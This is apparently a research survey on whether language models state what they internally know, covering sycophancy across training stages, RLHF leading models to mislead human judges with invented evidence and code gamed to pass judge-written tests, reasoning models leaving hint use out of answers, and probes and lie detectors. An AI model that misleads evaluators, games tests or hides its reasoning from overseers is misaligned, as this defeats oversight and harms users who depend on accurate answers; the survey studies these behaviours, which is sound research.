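When researchers used the Jacobian lens to compare Claude with its base model, they could not tell which stage of post-training had changed its reactions. Researchers often suspect preference training, because it rewards answers that people like, whether or not they match what the model has worked out. Studies that follow open models from stage to stage find that preference training can change how often a model contradicts what it knows, but that many gaps already exist in the base model or appear when developers fine-tune it on example answers.

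### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict human text | The base model already has the gap |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | The gap appears or grows before preference training begins |
| Preference training | The gap grows at the preference stage, and reversing the preferences shrinks it |
| Deliberate suppression of a topic | The gap affects that topic but not similar ones |
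| Answer format | The gap changes with the form of the question while the weights stay the same |

These causes can act together. Deliberate suppression explains the gap in the censored Chinese models well. Answer format explains part of the logic result, where changing the prompt shifted the threshold between YES and NO.

Preference training is harder to assess because the claim is both that it makes a model's answers less accurate and that the model keeps the information its answers no longer convey. A proper test would measure both in the same model just before and just after the preference stage. Suppose that beforehand a probe recovers the right answer to 80% of questions and the model states it for 75%. If the figures afterwards are 80% and 60%, the training has widened the gap from 5 points to 20. If they are 65% and 60%, the gap is still 5 points, and the model has probably lost knowledge.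 If they are 95% and 75%, the gap has grown to 20 points although the answers are as accurate as before.

Neither the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 nor the shopping study meets this standard.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program. The researchers had already fine-tuned both models on example answers, so comparing each model before and after RLHF isolates the effect of RLHF. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the outputs, with a bonus for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes for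 each answer and ten minutes for each program.

After RLHF, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Judges also accepted wrong outputs more often. Among items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward came from ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it came from general chat preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

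When one question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals instead, the model argued for the same wrong answer before and after RLHF. It first argued loosely about publishers' income, but after RLHF it invented evidence with precise sums of money, and a judge cited that evidence as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read and better at passing the few tests that judges wrote themselves. One faulty program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3%.

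For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for human feedback that matched the judges' ratings fairly well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was what the reward measured rather than reinforcement learning itself.

This is good evidence about what RLHF does to answers, but weak evidence of a gap, because a model that cannot find the right answer may still learn to argue well for a wrong one. The researchers looked for an internal sign of the errors using a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected a model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on their own models. Either the models did not represent their errors, or unintended errors look different in the activations from those trained in deliberately.

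### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known evidence that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes them less so. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in newer open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

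Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by between two and twenty, where the lead is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The lead is log(50/25), or 0.69. If post-training multiplies every difference between the options' log probabilities by five, the preferred answer's probability rises to about 97%. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, and the released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy.

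If post-training only multiplied the differences by a constant, the model's answer scores would still separate surer answers from less sure ones, and dividing by that constant would restore the original probabilities. Yao and colleagues did not test this. They found that confidence usually began to grow before preference training. In OLMo 2, an open model, the lead increased at every stage, including fine-tuning on example answers. In Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the lead grew through fine-tuning and preference training and then stopped growing.

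### The internal answer when a model agrees with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, offers a simple way to look for a gap, because a model may answer a question correctly on its own but switch when the user suggests a wrong answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) began multiple-choice questions with sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. Seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and each did so at least 46.6% of the time. They included the base models Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B.

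To see how the answer formed, the researchers applied the logit lens at each layer and rescaled the scores for the four options:

decision score of x = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the options score 1, 5, 4 and 3, for example, the third has a decision score of 3/4. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right and wrong answers scored about the same in the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the right answer began to score higher without the opinion, and the user's answer began to score higher with it. With the opinion, the right answer had no strong lead at any layer.

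This counts against the idea that the model first reaches the right answer and then gives a different one. The model has the knowledge, in that it can answer the plain question, but the opinion seems to stop that knowledge from shaping the answer. However, the logit lens can miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer, so a trained probe might still have found the knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also swapped in activations from the plain question, which cut agreement by 36% in Llama. They made the swap at the last of its 32 layers, where the activations largely determine the answer, so the result shows little about where the preference came from.

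Some of the agreement seems to come from seeing the option's letter rather than from deference. In tests by Yao and colleagues, a sentence that merely mentioned a letter, such as "One of the listed options is B", moved the models towards that option between half as much and fully as much as a professor's endorsement did.

When a model reasons before answering, researchers can compare its activations with the reasoning it writes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the activations predicted agreement with the user 15.2 points better than the text did, so much of the shift towards the user's answer did not show in the reasoning. In two Qwen models, the advantage was only 3 to 5 points, and it appeared only when the model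 strongly favoured the user's answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also tracks the model's preference between the two answers during reasoning, and concludes that reasoning reduces sycophancy but also masks it.

These studies examined finished models or unrelated base models, so they show what agreement looks like inside a model but not which training caused it.

### Which stage makes a model give way

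*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are more common among the starting model's high-reward answers than among its answers overall. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a mistaken user and three of them agree with the user. If two of the four highest-reward answers agree, agreeing answers make up 50% of that group, compared with 30% overall, so training towards high reward increases agreement. Agreement falls if only one of the four agrees, because the share is then 25%.

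*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that preference training can cause the gap. The researchers asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer, for example by telling it that it was wrong and should admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

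Much of this effect came from pairs that no person had judged. OLMo's developers had taken the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small one, assuming that the large model's answers were better. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase from DPO.

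Almost none of the pairs showed a user challenging an answer, so OLMo did not learn from examples of a model backing down. It seems to have picked up a general difference between the two Qwen models. This is strong evidence that the preference stage changed the behaviour, but the cause here was the choice of models, not people preferring flattery.

Other preference data had no such effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after every stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on example answers, every score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. The table gives their results for OLMo 3 7B, in per cent.

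| Test | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer under pressure | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The first row looks very different from the increase that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 7B, from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions and pressed the model with up to four increasingly forceful objections, including invented justifications and citations. The model already gave way to these objections so often before preference training that the rate had less room to rise.

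The base model's high score needs another check, because base models can change an answer even when nobody objects to it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the assistant's answer, then compared how often the model reversed it after an objection and after a neutral remark. When OLMo 3 7B had completed only the first part of pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, it reversed the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

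Even after subtracting such reversals, Huang and Cai found that most of the 30 model lines they followed already yielded to users' opinions before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra reversals caused by a user's opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added instructions and answers to the text it was learning to predict. Post-training typically changed the figure by about 11 points, in either direction.

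Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave in on. The final model's pattern was mostly predictable from the pattern after preference training, but only slightly from the base model's. Two models with similar average scores can therefore fail on different questions.

Yao and colleagues reconcile part of this evidence by separating the influence of a claim made before the question from the tendency to back down when challenged. Every base model they tested shifted towards the earlier claim, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and the post-trained models changed theirs more often at every level of confidence. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training reduced it.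 In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

### Gaps without preference training

Villuri and colleagues also ran their logic test on base models. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES almost every time, though its logit margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter base model had no such bias and was right 91.4% of the time. The bias therefore comes from pretraining and disappears with size. Post-training may have made it worse in the small model, whose average margin rose from 2.6 to 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but the two versions received differently formatted prompts, which could also explain the increase.

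A model can also fail to express doubt without any training to sound confident. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only to predict Classical Chinese, the written language of China's older literature. They then measured its perplexity on real and invented events. Perplexity is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

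perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i) ]

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/30, its perplexity is 30. Average perplexity was 31.3 for 92 real events and 74.7 for 92 invented ones, such as a Tang emperor's campaign against the Arab Empire. It was 132.8 for real events with an impossible detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

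The model did not express this in words. For example, given a prompt in which an envoy had returned with the art of flying, it wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the old texts often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model seems to have learned to begin familiar answers the same way.

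Unusual combinations of words also raise perplexity, so high perplexity isn't necessarily a judgement that a statement is false. The phrase counts are also a crude measure of doubt. But the model had no preference training, so such training cannot explain its lack of expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues also found no reliable increase in expressed doubt on unfamiliar questions in four English and three Japanese models that had no preference training.

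They conclude that a model needs explicit training, such as RLHF, to say that it does not know something. If so, preference training could narrow the gap. They also cite a 2022 study that taught GPT-3 to state fairly accurate levels of confidence by fine-tuning it on examples, so RLHF is not the only option.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* comes closest to testing the causal claim, because it measured both sides of the gap before and after post-training. It used pairs of sentences such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". One score is how often a model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, and the other is how often it picked that sentence when asked. The table shows the difference between the two scores, in percentage points averaged over 101 languages, and how each score changed.

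| Model | Gap, base | Gap, post-trained | Change in probability score | Change in stated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 21.9 | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 21.7 | 19.8 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 5.4 | −4.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 9.0 | 9.5 | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | −6.2 | −9.5 | −2.1 |

Post-training reduced the gap in four of the six models and increased it by only half a point in the other two. Languages with a large gap in the base model also tended to have a large one afterwards (rank correlation 0.60). In the two Gemma models, the gap shrank mainly because the probability score fell, so a smaller gap was not always an improvement. Gemma 4 ended up scoring higher when asked than on the probability measure. Some of the fall may be due to format, because the post-trained models received the sentences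 inside a chat template and the base models received them as plain text. The study treats post-training as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of the preference stage.

### How much preference training explains

The YES bias, the missing expressions of doubt and most of the grammar gap are present before preference training begins, so it cannot be their main cause. The evidence does support the narrower claim that preference training pushes a model's answers towards whatever distinguishes the preferred examples from the rejected ones. Depending on the data, that may be persuasiveness or readiness to give way to users, and different pairs can push the other way. Fine-tuning on example answers deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since several models already gave way at that stage.

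Training that penalises something in a model's output can also remove it from the model's written reasoning while leaving it in the activations, so written reasoning is not a safe substitute for an internal measure in such comparisons.

The second half of the causal claim, that the model keeps the right answer while stating the wrong one, remains largely untested at the preference stage. Blank and colleagues know that OLMo 3 had the right answer because the model had given it one turn earlier, but they did not look for that answer in the activations after the model gave way. Their reversed preferences make a direct test possible. If a probe recovered the right answer equally well from the version that gave way 35% of the time and the one that did so 0.6% of the time, the preference data would have changed what the model says and left its knowledge intact.

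## How to check whether a gap is real

A test that uses a probe is only as reliable as the probe, which can score well for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. Checks that take less work should come first, because they may reveal an ordinary explanation for an apparent gap.

Suppose that a chatbot praises almost every essay its users show it. A researcher collects 200 student essays, ten on each of 20 questions, of which examiners have graded 100 strong and 100 weak. When a user writes "This is my essay" and asks for an opinion, the model praises 99 of the strong essays and 95 of the weak ones. It may have judged the weak essays poor without saying so, or it may be unable to tell the difference. (All the numbers for this model are invented.)

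| Check, from cheapest to most expensive | Access needed | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in another form | Chat | The new question produced a new judgement |
| Read the written reasoning | Reasoning text | The reasoning also leaves things out |
| Read the answer scores | Token probabilities | The verdict exists only in the activations |
| Train a probe with controls | Activations and labels | The model does not use what the probe reads |
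| Describe the activations in words | Activations and a trained or calculated decoder | The description contains invented details |
| Change the activations | Control over the running model | The edit created a new answer |

### Asking again

The researcher presents the same essays as a stranger's work and asks whether each is strong or weak. The model calls 70 of the weak essays and 10 of the strong essays weak, so it agrees with the examiners on 160 of 200 essays, or 80%. If it had called 68 of the strong essays weak instead of 10, the new question would only have made its judgments harsher.

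This shows that the model can tell the essays apart, much as one of the censored Qwen models could judge its own answers. But the model may not have made this judgement while it was praising the essays.

A new question should differ from the old one in as few ways as possible. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of grammatical person by changing an expert's opinion from "I" to "they" and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. "This is my essay" is both a statement and in the first person, either of which may affect the answer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements instead of asking questions, and when they wrote in the first person.

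Even when only the grammatical person of a question changes, the result is hard to interpret. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used language models to simulate survey respondents and found that third-person questions changed their answers. The third-person wording may have made the models less likely to treat the question as a test of themselves, or it may have left them with no user to agree with. It may also have switched them from simulating one person to predicting what people in general would say. The experiment could not separate these explanations. If the last one applied to the essays, the 70 harsh verdicts would be predictions of the grade a typical teacher would give.

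### Reading the written reasoning

Suppose the model reasons in writing before it replies, and for 57 of the 95 weak essays it praised, it mentions a serious fault in its reasoning but not in its reply. This is better evidence than the stranger test because it comes from the same conversation as the praise, but it leaves the other 38 essays unexplained.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured this kind of omission in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized".

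In 55.4% of these cases, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The table shows how often each model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning only | Model | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 94.7% | QwQ-32B | 43.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | ERNIE-4.5-21B | 36.9% |
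| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92.5% | Seed-1.6-Flash | 32.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 88.3% | Nemotron-Nano-9B | 32.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 58.9% | Qwen3.5-27B | 19.6% |

In its reasoning on an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reached A, then wrote "But the answer key says C" and switched to the key's answer. Its whole response was "C". In another case, DeepSeek-R1 supported the hinted answer with a medical explanation that was not in its reasoning.

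The second case is more worrying. A one-letter answer leaves out every reason, not just the hint, and most of the omissions in the worst models were in one-letter answers. The reasoning also typically ran to thousands of tokens, so it had far more chances to contain a keyword, and some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", are ordinary words. A model might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without a hint. The 55.4% is therefore a fair estimate of how often someone who reads only the answer would miss a mention of the hint, but weak evidence that models selectively conceal hints.

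Young also cautions that written reasoning is more text the model generates, not a direct record of its computation. The model could still have judged the 38 praised essays with no criticism in the reasoning unfavorably, without writing that judgment down.

### What text alone cannot settle

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell whether the model is fabricating. Its example is the question of what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

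Suppose that honesty means responding correctly at least 90% of the time in each situation, by giving the conclusion in one and declining in the other. A model whose response depends only on the question gives each response with the same probability in both situations. It would have to give the conclusion at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

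The paper also considers models that can look things up. If checking the answer about Yamamoto would take more resources than the supervisor has, a real conclusion and an invented one look the same to the supervisor and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot teach the model to treat them differently. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on.

These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. A real model's response also depends on its training data, which would probably be different if the study existed. The proofs rule out only guaranteed detection, and text can still provide useful evidence. In the paper's experiments, four small models stated higher confidence when fabricating, so their confidence predicted correct answers with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Reversing the scale would give 0.64 to 0.72. Sampling several answers can also help, since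 invented details may vary from one answer to the next.

### Reading the answer scores

The same paper recommends measuring the entropy of each token:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum covers every token the model could have produced next. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 50% each, but only 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. On 200 questions, half of them designed to provoke fabrication, entropy separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.757. The researchers then simulated a supervisor who could check only 20% of the answers. Using entropy to choose which ones to check raised accuracy from 75.8% to 86.7%, while using length raised it to 82.8%.

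Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next word, but a model can assign high probability to a wrong word. Entropy failed as a check on citations, where the models were more certain when producing invented references than real ones.

For the essays, comparing the scores of two opposite verdicts is more informative. The researcher returns to the conversation with the essay's author, starts the reply with "Overall, this essay is", and compares the model's scores for "strong" and "weak" as the next word. "Strong" almost always scores higher, but by a smaller margin for weak essays, and this margin separates weak essays from strong ones with an AUC of 0.82. The researcher uses the essays on ten of the questions to set a new threshold for the margin. On the other ten questions, the verdicts based on this threshold agree with the examiners 75% of the time.

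Most of this gap would then be miscalibration, as in the logic problems, and a different prompt might fix it. If the AUC had been close to 0.5, the researcher would have needed a probe to look for a verdict.

### Training a probe with controls

A probe on the activations from the author's conversation classifies 84% of the essays correctly. But the probe may have learned to classify the essays itself, rather than to detect a classification the model had already computed.

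Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

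| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network can also memorise most of a set of meaningless labels, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the task.

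*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, which favours pure memorisation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences.

Researchers can check what else a probe might recognise besides the knowledge it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied activations from different positions in a model's reasoning. In one control, all activations at the same position shared a random label, so a probe could predict the labels only by recognising the position.

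The researcher picks a random label for each essay question and gives it to all ten essays on that question. The probe predicts 80% of these labels correctly, so it can evidently detect which question an essay answers. This would raise its accuracy on essay quality if some questions attracted weaker essays. When the researcher tests the probe on questions left out of its training, that accuracy falls from 84% to 79%.

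The labels may also correlate with surface features. If weak essays tend to be short and badly spelled, a classifier that uses only length and spelling mistakes might score 72%. The researcher therefore takes strong essays and breaks one step of the argument in each, without changing the length or spelling. If the simple classifier scores 50% on the original and altered essays and the probe scores 68%, the probe has detected something about the arguments.

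### Whose verdict the probe reads

The examiners supplied the labels, so the probe may have learned to predict what examiners think. The researcher can check this with the 40 essays on which the model disagreed with the examiners when it judged them as a stranger's work. The probe is probably reading something close to the model's own verdict if it agrees with the model on 30 of them, but probably not if it agrees with the examiners on 30.

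Truth probes have a similar problem, because researchers train them on simple facts that most people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may respond to how likely or coherent a statement sounds. It tested falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed, and found that the direction separating these from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. Truth and past belief were therefore largely separate for that probe, but this has to be checked for each probe.

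A probe may also read the answer the model is about to give rather than the correct one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model answers truthfully in every training example, the two answers are always the same, so the probe cannot learn to tell them apart. In its experiments, probes trained on truthful examples still read the truth in a lying model's middle layers, but gave the reverse in later ones. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive examples where possible, and using the same probe, unchanged, in every condition.

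*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept. If the same happened with the essays, a probe might seem to show that the model had come to consider an essay good when it had only settled on praising it.

### Describing and changing the activations

As Belinkov notes, a probe can look only for a property that someone chose in advance. Tools that describe activations in words can suggest other properties. Suppose such a tool mentions a weak argument for 50 of the 95 weak essays that the model praised, and for 8 of the 99 strong ones. The difference between these rates is better evidence than the 50 alone, because the tool might mention a weak argument for any essay. If the tool also describes the user as anxious, that is only a possible explanation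 for the praise and needs testing, because these tools' descriptions include made-up details.

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations. Removing some properties that were easy to read made little difference to the model's predictions.

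To test whether the model uses the probe's direction to reach its verdict, the researcher removes that direction while the model is judging the essays as a stranger's work. Agreement with the examiners falls from 80% to 58%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 79%, so the model evidently does use the probe's direction. Removing the direction while the model is talking to the author may change nothing, even if the model has a verdict, because it may already be ignoring that verdict in its replies.

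The researcher then returns to the author's conversation and removes a direction that represents the user as the writer of the essay. The model now praises 45 weak essays instead of 95, and 96 strong ones instead of 99. This is good evidence that the model was withholding criticism because the user wrote the essay. If praise for strong essays had also fallen by half, the edit would only have made the model harsher overall. If nothing had changed, the researcher might have chosen the wrong layer or direction.

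### What the model believed

Even this result would not prove that the praise was a lie. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a researcher has to know what the model believed when it gave the praise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers usually infer this from what the model says in a different context, even though a prompt can change a model's beliefs.

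Researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. When they gave it less plausible roles, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen. Similarly, telling a model that the user wrote an essay might make it judge the essay by a gentler standard, in which case its praise would be sincere.

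A model may also give a false answer for a reason other than deception. In another test, the user asked for a single letter and said that the correct one would help them make a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, but often added that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was refusing while still following an instruction to reply with one letter.

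*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a practical definition of belief. It asks a model each question five times, with the model acting as an ordinary assistant, and keeps the questions that the model consistently answers correctly. If the model contradicts one of these answers while playing a character, the paper counts that as a lie. The rule is clear and repeatable, but it assumes that the model still holds the belief during the role-play, which Smith and colleagues question.

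Even when researchers plant a belief in a model, they still have to check that the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts through prompts or fine-tuning, then encouraged them to scrutinise their beliefs. This weakened the prompted beliefs more than the fine-tuned ones, as measured by a truth probe.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that act as well as talk. When two statements in a conversation conflict, neither is obviously the real belief. Suppose the essay model had praised 99 strong essays and 95 weak ones, could also enter essays in a competition, and entered 80 of the strong ones but only 9 of the weak ones. If it was trying to win, these choices would suggest that it considered the weak essays poor.

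### When honest reporting can be trained

A developer who confirms the gap will want to train the model to report its verdict. Friedl and colleagues analyse this problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the model's decisions and diamonds for its reward. In the essay case, arrows run from an essay's quality to its text, from the text to the model's answer, and from the answer to the reward. Quality can affect the reward directly only if the evaluator can observe the quality.

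If the reward goes to true answers, the model does best by giving its honest best guess. A model that is 70% sure an essay is weak has an expected reward of 0.7 for answering "weak" and 0.3 for answering "strong". Random marking errors need not change this. If the evaluator marks 10% of answers wrongly at random, the expected rewards are 0.66 and 0.34, so the honest answer still has the higher expected reward. Predictable errors are more harmful. If the evaluator thinks every long essay is strong, the model gets more reward by calling long, weak essays strong.

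A model's honest answers can still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers are the same if the information available to the model settles the question and the model is capable enough to understand how its environment works. They assume that developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, that the model correctly perceives what it observes, and that an answer does not change the facts on which its reward depends. Feedback on an essay could violate the last assumption if the reward depended on how well the student revised the essay.

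Even when these conditions hold and the marking contains no errors, training may produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator. A developer might try to avoid human error by using the probe as the evaluator, but training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable.
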